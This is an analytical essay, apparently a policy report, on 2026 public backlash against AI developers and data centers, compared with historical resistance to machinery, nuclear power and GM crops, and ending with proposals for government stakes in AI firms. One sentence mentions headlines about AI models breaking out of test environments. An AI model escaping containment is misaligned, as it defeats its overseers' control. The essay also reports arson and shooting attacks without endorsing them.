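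The UMass researchers think the data center backlash and the Democratic victories are related, because Republicans had tied themselves to an unpopular industry. The Newsweek ratings reported in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) give this some support. Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republican politicians therefore disagreed with about half of their own voters. But the UMass survey measured opposition to data centers in August, and does not show how many people changed their vote because of it.

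Anger at Trump explains the local measures much less well. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, sees little difference between Democrats and Republicans in how the areas that passed restrictions voted. He spoke at a Newsweek event that Mills (2026) describes in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Someone who liked Trump could vote for a Republican senator and against a data center on the same ballot, and many people must have done so.

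### How a local veto works when few people vote on AI

Cygnal asked people after the election what had driven their vote, and AI came last, at 1 percent. But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, people put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

The two answers are consistent, because someone choosing a senator has to weigh many issues at once, and AI rarely outweighs concerns like grocery prices. A ballot measure covers a single issue. Suppose that 70 percent of a town dislikes a proposed data center but only 1 percent considers it the most important issue in the country. That 1 percent will barely affect the Senate race, but a measure to block the data center will pass easily, since everyone who votes on it can oppose the project without giving up anything else they want.

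Putting the question on the ballot also takes few people. An initiative in an Ohio city generally needs signatures equal to 10 percent of the votes cast there in the last election for governor. If 4,000 people voted, 400 signatures are enough, and a few determined neighbors can collect them in a month or two.

A 1 percent share also limits how much AI can have affected the races for Congress. Andrews won South Carolina by 4.4 points. If 1 percent of voters there switched from Graham to her because of AI, she would still have won by 2.4 points had they not switched. The real effect may have been larger, because the nickname made the issue unusually prominent there and because Cygnal's question probably misses some of it. For example, a voter who named the cost of living might have been thinking of an electricity bill that a data center had pushed up.

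Politicians cannot ignore the subject, even though its salience is low. Shapiro promoted a $20 billion Amazon data center project in June 2025. By August 2026 he was announcing what he called "the strictest guardrails in the nation", with binding standards on electricity costs and water use. He had a comfortable lead at the time and probably saw no reason to give his opponent an issue on which three-quarters of the state agreed with her.

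### Delayed projects, moratoriums and lawsuits

Local opposition was delaying projects well before the election. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $98 billion in projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. That figure, like The American Prospect's count for early 2026, combines blocked projects with delayed ones. Some blocked projects also resume. After the Tucson city council unanimously rejected a large data center called Project Blue in August 2025, the developer redesigned the cooling to use less water and continued the project outside the city limits.

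A statewide moratorium is harder to avoid than a local one. In 2026, New York became the first state to impose one when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on large new data centers.

Residents outside the United States have used the same kind of veto. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, the council approved a huge data center for Meta in December 2021. A local party that opposed the project came first in the municipal election three months later, and Meta gave up the plan that summer. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so concerns about land, water and power are evidently enough to stop a data center, even without any fear of AI.

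Other legal limits apply to the use of AI products. In September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). They are the two largest school districts in the country. Developers lose little immediately, since students can still use chatbots at home, but many people would have learned to rely on them at school.

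On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a suit by Florida in June. They say the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases helped with suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Most states elect their attorneys general, so the suits suggest ambitious politicians think suing an AI company is popular. If the states win, judges could order changes to how ChatGPT works, which a town cannot do by refusing a building permit.

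The closest thing so far to a national ban on a developer's product was an order from Italy's data protection authority. In March 2023 it told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about a month until it had made changes the authority wanted. The order was based on privacy law and had no mass movement behind it. It shows that a government can withhold permission quickly and that a company can regain it within weeks.

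### Strikes and attacks

Most strikes over AI have been against employers that use it. American video game performers struck for nearly a year from July 2024, largely to stop studios from using AI to copy their voices and movements without consent, and won protections in the contract they ratified in July 2025. The studios lost time and money, but the strike took nothing from the companies that train frontier models. In Michigan, younger union members told Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns there, that they feared for the careers they were just starting, though such fear has so far led to few strikes.

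There has also been some violence. In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Earlier that month someone had fired about a dozen shots at the house of an Indianapolis city councilor who supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests, based on a journalist's impression rather than polling, that some people who would never attend a protest about superintelligence sympathize with attacks on chief executives. It attributes the protests' failure to attract them to hedged demands, such as asking companies to promise a pause if every other company pauses too.

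### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely seen warning about AI in 2026 came from inside the industry. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, who had done three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced he was leaving Anthropic because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and the company did not yet have a plan, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Two more AI researchers resigned, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

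AI researchers had given similar warnings for years with much less effect. Brian Merchant gives several reasons why this one spread. In 2023 people could dismiss AI executives as eccentrics, but by 2026 their companies were among the richest in the world and their products were everywhere. People had also seen more of the harm, including the physical effects of data centers, and had read headlines all summer about models breaking out of test environments.

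Merchant, who does not share the fear of extinction, has often accused the industry of "doom marketing", or exaggerating the danger to make its products seem powerful. But he wants people to direct their fear at the companies and their executives. In his follow-up, *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say*, Merchant (2026) asks why anyone who believed there was even a small chance of killing everybody would keep building. That question is damaging whether or not the danger is real, because the executives are either reckless enough to keep building despite their own warnings or are using warnings they don't believe to frighten people into buying software.

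Coxon probably did not change many votes. Opinion had turned against data centers six months before he resigned, and two months after he resigned, AI still ranked last on Cygnal's list. He may have had more influence on legislators and on colleagues who needed little prompting to speak out.

### Use beside dislike

More than a billion people use AI products. OpenAI alone reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. Those numbers show no sign that dislike of AI is leading people to refuse to use it, though some sign should be visible by now if it were.

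The closest the public has come to a mass boycott helped another AI developer. After OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract at the end of February 2026, many people deleted ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps in the United States. Those users were punishing one company for its politics while continuing to use a frontier model. The threat of such a boycott gives a company reason to change its behavior, but not to stop building AI.

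### Where this falls on the scale of rejection

| Step | Evidence by early December 2026 | Cost to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | About half of Americans more concerned than excited, and around 70% against a local data center | Goodwill, and some allies in Congress |
| Local vetoes and refusals | 40 of 41 ballot contests, dozens of delayed projects, one boycott that moved users to a rival | Sites, time and some customers |
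| Legal limits | New York's moratorium, Pennsylvania's rules, school bans, suits by nine states | Slower building and legal risk, with the suits undecided |
| Ban or forced break-up | No lasting case, though Italy lost access to ChatGPT for a month in 2023 | Very little |
| Physical attack | A few incidents | Security, and fear among staff |

Rejection in the United States has therefore firmly reached the second step and begun to reach the third. Of the five premises behind the prediction, the first has the most support, since large majorities see some harm in AI or in the buildings it needs. The second, that people blame the developers, has less support. Voters want a crackdown on AI companies, but a good part of the anger is about electricity bills and water. A company might calm some of that anger by paying for its own power and using less water, as Shapiro's rules assume.

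The third premise holds locally but not nationally. A determined minority can get a measure onto a town's ballot and the majority will pass it, but no national majority yet appears to put AI ahead of the cost of living. This level of opposition is enough to impose costly limits but far too little for an overthrow. On the fifth premise, opponents have had more help from officials than they might have expected, because governors of both parties moved toward their position before the election. Trump did not, and he blamed the hostility to AI on Chinese interference.

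The fourth premise, that developers depend on something the public can withhold, is the hardest to judge. Developers need land and power, but nobody has shown that one trained a smaller model, or delayed training one, because a town turned it down. Mamo warns against treating the local votes as a national mandate, since parts of the country still want the investment.

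## Earlier cases of popular resistance to a technology

It is too early to know whether the votes against data centers will slow AI down, but we know how older attempts to stop a technology turned out. English workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century mostly lost. Opponents of nuclear power won in Austria and Germany, as did opponents of growing genetically modified crops in most of Europe. But the winners usually stopped a technology only in their own country, and companies carried on with it elsewhere.

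### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machines between 1811 and 1816, often in organized raids. They signed threatening letters as Ned Ludd, a weaver who probably never existed. Around Nottingham, knitters broke stocking frames. The stocking frame had been invented more than 200 years earlier, and the knitters complained that employers were using it to cut wages and turn out shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, skilled cloth finishers called croppers attacked machines that could replace them, and in Lancashire a crowd burned a steam-powered weaving mill.

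The croppers had tried the law first. A Tudor statute banned one of the machines they feared, and they asked Parliament to enforce it, but it was repealed in 1809. The knitters got a bill to regulate their trade through the House of Commons in 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it. Hardly any of these workers could vote, and they could block only individual machines, until the owners replaced them.

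The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites while it was fighting Napoleon. In March 1812, the Frame-Breaking Act made destroying a stocking or lace frame punishable by death. Parliament reduced the penalty to transportation for life at the end of 1813, then restored the death penalty in 1817. In January 1813 alone, the authorities hanged 17 men at York for the murder of a manufacturer, an attack on a mill, and robberies.

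Some Nottingham employers raised wages for a while, but the machines kept spreading. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 100,000 twenty years later, despite three days of riots against them in Lancashire in 1826.

The Luddites lost partly because they had no votes and no court that would help them. Most opponents of AI have both, so they may not lose as the Luddites did, although people who compare the two groups usually mean that they will. Machine-breaking would be harder now, because a cropper worked near the machine that threatened his job, while a translator who loses work to a chatbot may live thousands of miles from the computers that run it.

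### The Swing riots and the threshing machine

The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830, when farm laborers started breaking threshing machines, which separate grain from chaff. Threshing by hand could provide half of the laborers' winter income, and a machine let one worker do the job of five or ten. The riots spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials.

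Historians have also blamed the riots on a bad harvest, the loss of common land and news of revolution in France. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to measure how much the machines mattered. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements, mostly for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers listing their customers. They added machines mentioned in official farming surveys, then compared the result with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one or more.

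That difference could mislead, because farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, and some other feature of a parish might have encouraged both. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as a natural experiment. Early threshing machines paid only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. A parish with only heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.214 fewer riots, after allowing for region, population and other differences. If soil affected riots only through the machines, then

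extra riots per machine = 0.214 / 0.033 ≈ 6.5

The figure of 6.5 riots per recorded machine is surprisingly large, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots, but the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of these. If the records missed machines at about that rate everywhere, the figure would be roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine.

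The assumption about soil is the weak point, because wheat districts might have suffered more in 1830 for other reasons, such as the harvest. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with light and heavy soil had similar unrest before 1830 and similar spending on the poor, which makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the government carried out only 19 and transported about 480 people. Some Norfolk magistrates had advised farmers to give up their machines, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates to stop giving such advice.

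The rioters still had more success than the Luddites. Farmers in many places were slow to bring the machines back, since hand threshing was cheap when so many laborers needed work. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas, but this finding is weak evidence because the published article leaves it out.

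The finding most relevant to AI is that the link between threshing machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town. Laborers there could probably leave for a factory job instead of rioting. Most people who lose their jobs to AI will have a similar way out if it replaces one occupation at a time, but they may not if it replaces many at once. Unlike a farmer, who could return to hand threshing without losing much, a company that gives up AI may lose its customers to a competitor that keeps using it.

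### Zwentendorf

Austria is the clearest case of a public stopping a technology by voting. The country's first commercial nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube near Vienna, was already finished when the government called a referendum on whether to start it. *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group PLAGE, reports that the plant had all its permits and that the strongest argument for opening it was that the country could not waste so much money.

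Opponents of Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant included left-wing groups, the geology professor Alexander Tollmann, and mothers who went on hunger strike outside the chancellor's office. They had no legal means of blocking the plant until party politics led to a referendum. *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, from the House of Austrian History (hdgö), explains that Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted some opposition members of parliament to share responsibility for starting the plant, and turned to a popular vote when they refused.

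On November 5, 1978, Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant by 1,606,777 to 1,576,709, or 50.47 to 49.53 percent, on a turnout of 64 percent. The plant would have opened if about 15,000 no voters had voted yes. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month.

Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some people may have voted against him rather than the plant. That probably explains part of the close result, but opposition to the plant outlasted the campaign. In a 1980 survey of 1,500 Austrians that PLAGE cites, 52.5 percent were still against starting it. Kreisky stayed in office, and his party won its best result ever six months after the referendum.

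Governments kept looking for ways to start the plant, but its owners gave up in March 1985, a year before the Chernobyl disaster. By then the plant had cost them 14 billion schillings, about €1 billion, according to *After the referendum* on the plant's website. Austria could manage without the plant because it had plenty of hydropower, could import electricity, and built a conventional power station nearby. The nuclear ban is still in force after 48 years and has been part of the constitution since 1999.

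Voters could do the same to a finished data center, but its owner could recover more of the cost. Chips make up most of that cost, and the owner could move them to another site. The owner would have to do so quickly, because chips that sat idle for seven years, as Zwentendorf did, would be nearly worthless.

### Germany's exit from nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power in Germany needed almost half a century to end its use there. In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the southwest, and the power company never built it. Opponents elsewhere used permit hearings and lawsuits, and some state governments took their side. An experimental reactor at Kalkar was finished in 1985 but never started, because the state of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to issue the final permit.

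None of this closed the reactors that were already running. Closing them required a share of national power, which the Green Party gained in 1998 when it joined a coalition government. The coalition negotiated limits on each reactor's remaining output with the power companies and put them into law in 2002. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Within days of the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011, Merkel ordered the oldest reactors shut down. In June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

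Germany's last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because Russia had cut off gas supplies. Polls that month found that most Germans opposed closing them. The public had changed its mind, but the exit continued because the law required it, the companies had planned for it and the reactors had no new fuel. In 2021 the government had agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion, after the constitutional court found that they deserved some compensation.

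Germany replaced its nuclear power with coal, gas, wind, solar and imports, some of them from French reactors. It could also spread the closures over decades, because a reactor built in 1985 is much the same machine in 2020. A law that let today's AI models run for a fixed number of years would hardly affect developers, who replace their models within months. To affect them, the law would have to cover models that do not exist yet.

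### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s, as American GM soybeans began to arrive. The British government had admitted in 1996 that people were probably dying from eating beef infected with mad cow disease. People learned from this to distrust officials who told them food was safe, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. Environmental groups campaigned against the crops, activists destroyed field trials, and supermarkets took products with GM ingredients off their shelves.

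The opponents' main advantage was that nobody may grow a GM crop in the European Union without authorization. National governments have a say in the decision, and an authorization lasts at most ten years before it needs renewal, according to the European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation*. The EU approved no new GM crops or foods between late 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but the ruling did not lead European farmers to plant the crops. EUbusiness reports that six countries, including France and Germany, banned the growing of MON 810, a maize the EU had approved.

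A 2015 directive made it easier for EU countries to opt out of growing GM crops. Nineteen countries asked to keep MON 810, a GM maize, out of all or part of their territory, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/321* (2016). According to Guerrero's *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual 2025* (2025), MON 810 is still the only GM crop that farmers may grow in the EU, and Spain has about 95 percent of the area planted with it.

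The resistance has therefore lasted nearly 30 years, though it is weakening. In June 2026 the EU adopted looser rules for some gene-edited plants, which will apply from July 2028. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the old rules, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026).

Europe rejected growing GM crops much more firmly than it rejected using them. Its farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soy and maize, and shoppers buy the meat. This is probably the closest parallel to AI, because a country could refuse data centers while its people went on using models that run abroad. Using foreign models would be even easier than importing soybeans, which have to be shipped and clear customs. To keep out the models too, a country would have to block access to them, as the EU's AI Act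 allows in serious cases.

### How German opposition moved biotechnology abroad

In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it would stop developing GM crops for Europe and move the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina. It expected to cut 140 jobs in Europe. A board member, Stefan Marcinowski, blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians, according to Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations*. The following month, BASF (2012) also said the move suited the business because its main markets were in North and South America. Both reasons can be true, since Europe would have been a bigger market if its governments had let farmers plant the crops.

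In the 1980s, German drug companies were among the first to explore genetic engineering, and the new Green Party and its allies opposed them, comparing escaped bacteria to nuclear fallout. The chemical and drug company Hoechst suffered most. It wanted to make insulin from modified bacteria in Frankfurt, but in 1985 a Green became environment minister of the state of Hesse, and his ministry revoked and blocked its permits. A later government restored them. In November 1989 a court stopped construction because parliament had never specifically allowed the use of gene technology, as the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* reported. Hoechst got its approval in 1994, according to The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst go-ahead for gentech plant* (1994).

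Other companies went to the United States rather than wait. Bain's *New Biotech Lab To Give BASF U.S. Presence* describes an "exodus" in which BASF chose Massachusetts for a $100 million laboratory, Bayer chose Connecticut and California, and Henkel chose California. Meanwhile, Germans accepted foreign-made genetically engineered medicines with little complaint.

Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, studied six of these companies over the period 1980 to 1990, using 18 interviews, company documents and newspaper reports. They found that the activists won by making biotechnology an awkward cause for an ambitious executive to support, rather than through boycotts or legislation. Some scientists did not tell their children what they worked on. Delay also helped the activists. One executive estimated that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30 percent, while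 spending 50 percent too much on development cut it by only 10 percent.

The companies that did best were specialists in medicines, such as Boehringer Mannheim, which got permission within a few months to expand a plant in conservative Bavaria. Bayer and Hoechst also made chemicals, which gave many of their executives other businesses to protect. Six companies are too few to be sure of the reason. But if Weber and colleagues are right, public hostility might discourage Google, which has a large business besides AI to protect, more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have little other business.

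Moving abroad is easier for an AI developer than for a drug laboratory in one way, because the developer can serve its old customers from the new country within a day. But it needs far more electricity, and American export controls could stop it from taking its best chips or models.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Legal point at which opponents could block it | Visible accident | Substitute | Did the state want it for war or revenue? | Result |
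|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | None after 1809 | No | Hand work | Only indirectly | Machines kept spreading |
| Swing riots | None | No | Hand threshing | No | Delayed in some areas |
| Zwentendorf | Referendum | No | Hydropower, coal, imports | For electricity | Stopped |
| German nuclear power | Permits, courts, then federal law | Chernobyl and Fukushima | Coal, gas, renewables, imports | For electricity | Stopped by 2023 |
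| GM crops in the EU | Authorization and national bans | None from GM crops | Ordinary crops, imported feed | No | Growing mostly stopped, use continued |
| German biotech drugs | Permits and courts | None from biotechnology | Medicines made abroad | For industry | Delayed, partly moved abroad |

Whether opponents had a legal way to block the technology fits the outcomes of these cases best. Everyone who stopped or seriously delayed a technology had one, while both groups of machine-breakers lacked one. It need not be a vote on the technology itself. In 1987, Italians voted to repeal a law that let a national committee choose sites for nuclear plants when regions failed to, and another that rewarded towns for hosting them. Neither vote banned nuclear power, but Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. However, the machine-breakers also could not elect their parliament, so these cases cannot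 show whether having a legal way to block the technology mattered more than democracy in general.

American opponents of AI have many opportunities to block data centers, which planning boards can refuse, but very few to block models, which developers can train and sell without a license. The German court that stopped Hoechst treated a new technology as forbidden until parliament allowed it, whereas American courts generally assume the reverse.

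The public can reject a technology without an accident. Austrians voted against nuclear power five months before the accident at Three Mile Island, and people have opposed GM crops although nobody has traced a disaster to them. But an accident can lead to a quick decision where opposition already exists, as Fukushima did in Germany, where the laws, the Green Party and the protest movement were already in place. An AI disaster in a country with no organized opposition might lead only to an inquiry.

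The availability of a substitute explains less than one might expect about whether resistance succeeded. The machine-breakers had the best substitute, since people could still thresh and weave by hand. Who pays for using the substitute seems to matter more. A mill owner who went back to hand work would have lost business to the mill in the next town. Austria spread the cost of replacing Zwentendorf over millions of electricity customers, who barely noticed. AI is closer to the mill, because a company that gave it up would lose business to its competitors unless a law stopped them all at once.

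The effect of the state's own interest is hardest to judge, because none of the governments that gave way needed the technology for its armed forces. France, which had nuclear weapons, a state-owned power company and little domestic oil or gas, kept connecting new reactors to the grid until 1999, long after Chernobyl. Austria's government wanted nuclear power for ordinary economic reasons, and Kreisky staked his reputation on the plant, but the public still rejected it. The American military already uses frontier models, so the US government would probably resist a national ban on AI, as France resisted giving up nuclear power, rather than give way as Austria did. A town could still refuse a data center.

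## How public anger and state control affect each other

A government that needs AI for its armed forces has a reason to protect developers from an angry public. But public anger can push a government to take partial ownership of a developer. A developer that works for the government can also lose staff and customers as a result. The 2026 proposals for public ownership are the best evidence that anger can lead to state control, although none had made much progress by October.

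### The proposals for public ownership

In the first week of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump both suggested that the public should own part of the leading AI companies. Trump said the public could become "a partner with the companies" (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Under the plan officials were discussing with OpenAI, the company would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to households. People in the industry had stakes of 1 to 5 percent in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

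Sanders wanted to force AI companies to hand over ten times as much. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, describes the bill he introduced on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the commission would vote the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI business.

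Sanders's reasons were jobs, privacy and mental health rather than military advantage, and he wanted Americans to be able to "slow it down". According to Axios, Trump and some industry leaders apparently hoped that sharing the wealth would make AI more popular. In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 percent of the company to reduce political pressure on itself.

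Public anger probably explains why politicians took up the idea of a government stake so openly in an election year, but not where the idea came from. Altman and White House officials had been discussing a stake for more than a year, since well before opinion turned against data centers in early 2026. Trump also likes government stakes in general. His administration had invested in at least 10 companies by June (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026), and hardly anyone was protesting against most of them.

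Anthropic seems to have stayed out of talks about a government stake. A source told Reuters in July that the company and the White House had not discussed one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Trump's claim in June that he was talking to the big AI companies surprised several of them, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

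Trump gave his clearest answer to TIME on September 28, when he ruled out nationalizing the frontier developers but said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Sanders's bill has much worse prospects. Mollenkamp thought it unlikely to become law under Republicans (2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*), and it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

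Whether the stake could calm anyone depends heavily on its size. Sanders's estimate of $1,000 a year for each American assumes a 5 percent annual payout, and at that rate smaller stakes would produce much smaller checks.

| Holding | Value | Yearly payout per American |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | About $6 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | About $100 |
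| 50% of all the companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | About $1,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic. In early June investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, so a 5 percent dividend on all its shares would have cost about $45 billion a year. Its annualized revenue in May was about $47 billion, before expenses. The fund could raise the money by selling shares instead, but it would gradually lose its votes.

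### What a 5 percent holding would control

A 5 percent stake would give the government almost no control over OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies separate ownership from control. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, explains that a nonprofit with 26 percent of OpenAI's stock appoints the company's whole board. At Anthropic, one "Class T" share lets a trust appoint most of the directors, and one "Class F" share gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the votes.

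If Anthropic's other shares divide the remaining 49.9 percent of the votes equally, a 5 percent holding would carry about 2.5 percent, and even Sanders's 50 percent would carry only about 25 percent. His commission then couldn't block anything the founders wanted unless the law also overrode the special shares.

A government that wanted control of Anthropic could take only the two special shares. Porcaro suggests that this might be cheap. Those shares have no claim on Anthropic's profits, so the government could argue that it owes far less than the company's value. Ordinary shareholders might also have a weak claim to compensation, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and because it warned investors that the trust might act against their interests.

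Porcaro admits that his approach is novel and that a court might be skeptical. The founders would surely argue that control of a trillion-dollar company is worth a great deal, whatever dividend the share pays. The government would still need legal authority for the taking, and engineers could still leave. But his argument shows that the price of a whole company is a poor guide to what it would cost to control it.

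### When the regulator owns shares

A government that owns part of a developer loses money when it restricts it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion and would give the government a reason to help the company grow. If officials found a dangerous ability in a new OpenAI model, and delaying the release would cut the company's value by a tenth, the delay would cost a government with a 5 percent stake about $4 billion.

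Japan has had a similar conflict for decades. Japanese law requires the government to own more than a third of Japan Tobacco, and health campaigners have long blamed this for the country's weak smoking rules. Tobacco growers also lobby the ruling party, so it is hard to tell how much the government's stake has weakened the rules.

The US government already faces some of this conflict because it takes 21 percent of a company's taxable income. A 5 percent stake adds fairly little to that in the long run. But a share price falls visibly on the day of an unwelcome decision, while lost tax revenue appears years later, if at all.

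A stake in only one developer might be worse. If OpenAI gives the government shares and Anthropic does not, officials who review both companies' models will have a financial reason to favor OpenAI. The government is also already fighting Anthropic in court.

Sanders's fund would have a much bigger conflict of interest than Trump's. His commission is supposed to be able to slow AI down, but its fund would also pay for everyone's checks. If the companies' value fell 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion. Voters who had come to rely on the checks might then object to the restrictions that Sanders wants the commission to impose.

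### Ackerman's case for confiscation

In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the public should take AI companies from their owners without compensation (Ackerman, 2026). AI researchers say that their products might kill everyone, and executives expect to eliminate white-collar jobs. Ackerman reasons that if they are telling the truth, a handful of rich men control a weapon of mass destruction, and if they are lying to raise share prices, they are committing fraud. He thinks either case justifies confiscation, which he calls a question of sovereignty, and he proposes using the Defense Production Act to do it.

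Ackerman's legal case for confiscating AI companies under the Defense Production Act is weak, because the Act lost its requisition power in 1953 and the Constitution requires just compensation. His proposal is also in tension with his objection to AI companies "embedding" themselves in the security state, since confiscation under a defense law would put their models directly in that state's hands. He would presumably answer that a left-wing government would use the models differently, but the next government might not.

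Many readers on Instagram mistook his column for a call to bail out the companies and were furious. One pointed to the large sums that France paid owners when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. This reaction complicates the idea that public anger makes seizure easier. Angry voters may forgive a politician for taking over a developer but not for paying its shareholders a trillion dollars, and courts would require the payment.

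Voters might accept a takeover more readily if the companies had already failed. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two developers into public agencies if investors abandon them. Research would go to something like a national laboratory, and regional utilities would run the computers. Public rejection could then lead to state ownership by accident, since boycotts and blocked data centers would help lower the companies' price. The plan's weak point is keeping staff, because it would pay researchers civil-service salaries and let anyone who objects leave, and many of the best probably would.

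### Masnick's criticism of Trump's plan

Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, objects to the way Trump would get the shares. In *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), he argues that reporters describe the plan as a dividend for the public when it is closer to the president "demanding a cut" from companies he could otherwise attack. He also accuses Republicans and their Silicon Valley donors of hypocrisy because they call Democrats socialists and denounced President Biden's mild AI rules, but have said little about the government taking shares in private companies.

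OpenAI may have made its offer under threat, since the Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's best models three weeks before the offer was reported. But Altman had been promoting the idea for a year, which makes it look more like his own strategy than a response to threats. Masnick goes too far when he says that Trump's demand is "way worse" than anything a Democrat has proposed. Sanders is an independent, but he sits with the Democrats in the Senate, and his bill would take half of each company by law.

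Masnick also asks who would suffer if AI shares crashed. Fortune (2026) had raised a similar worry, calling a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That criticism would be fair if the government bought the shares, but if the companies donate them, the public can lose only the payments it was expecting. That loss would still matter to people who had planned around $1,000 a year.

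### When government ties make a developer unpopular

Staff have objected to military work for years. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. But in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, and that July it was one of four developers to receive Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

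The same conflict returned during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over her company's Pentagon deal. OpenAI kept the contract but added language about domestic surveillance. Semafor reported that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House improved its reputation with the engineers it wanted to hire. This is fairly good evidence that a developer loses goodwill among its staff when it cooperates with the government, though OpenAI evidently thought the loss acceptable.

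Many individual customers reacted similarly, deleting ChatGPT and downloading Claude. Businesses have a reason to do the opposite, because a company that hopes for defense contracts may avoid a supplier the government dislikes, whatever its managers think of autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors the Pentagon dispute could make customers delay purchases, give them up or demand extra contractual protection. Companies list even remote risks in such filings, however, so the warning does not show how many customers left.

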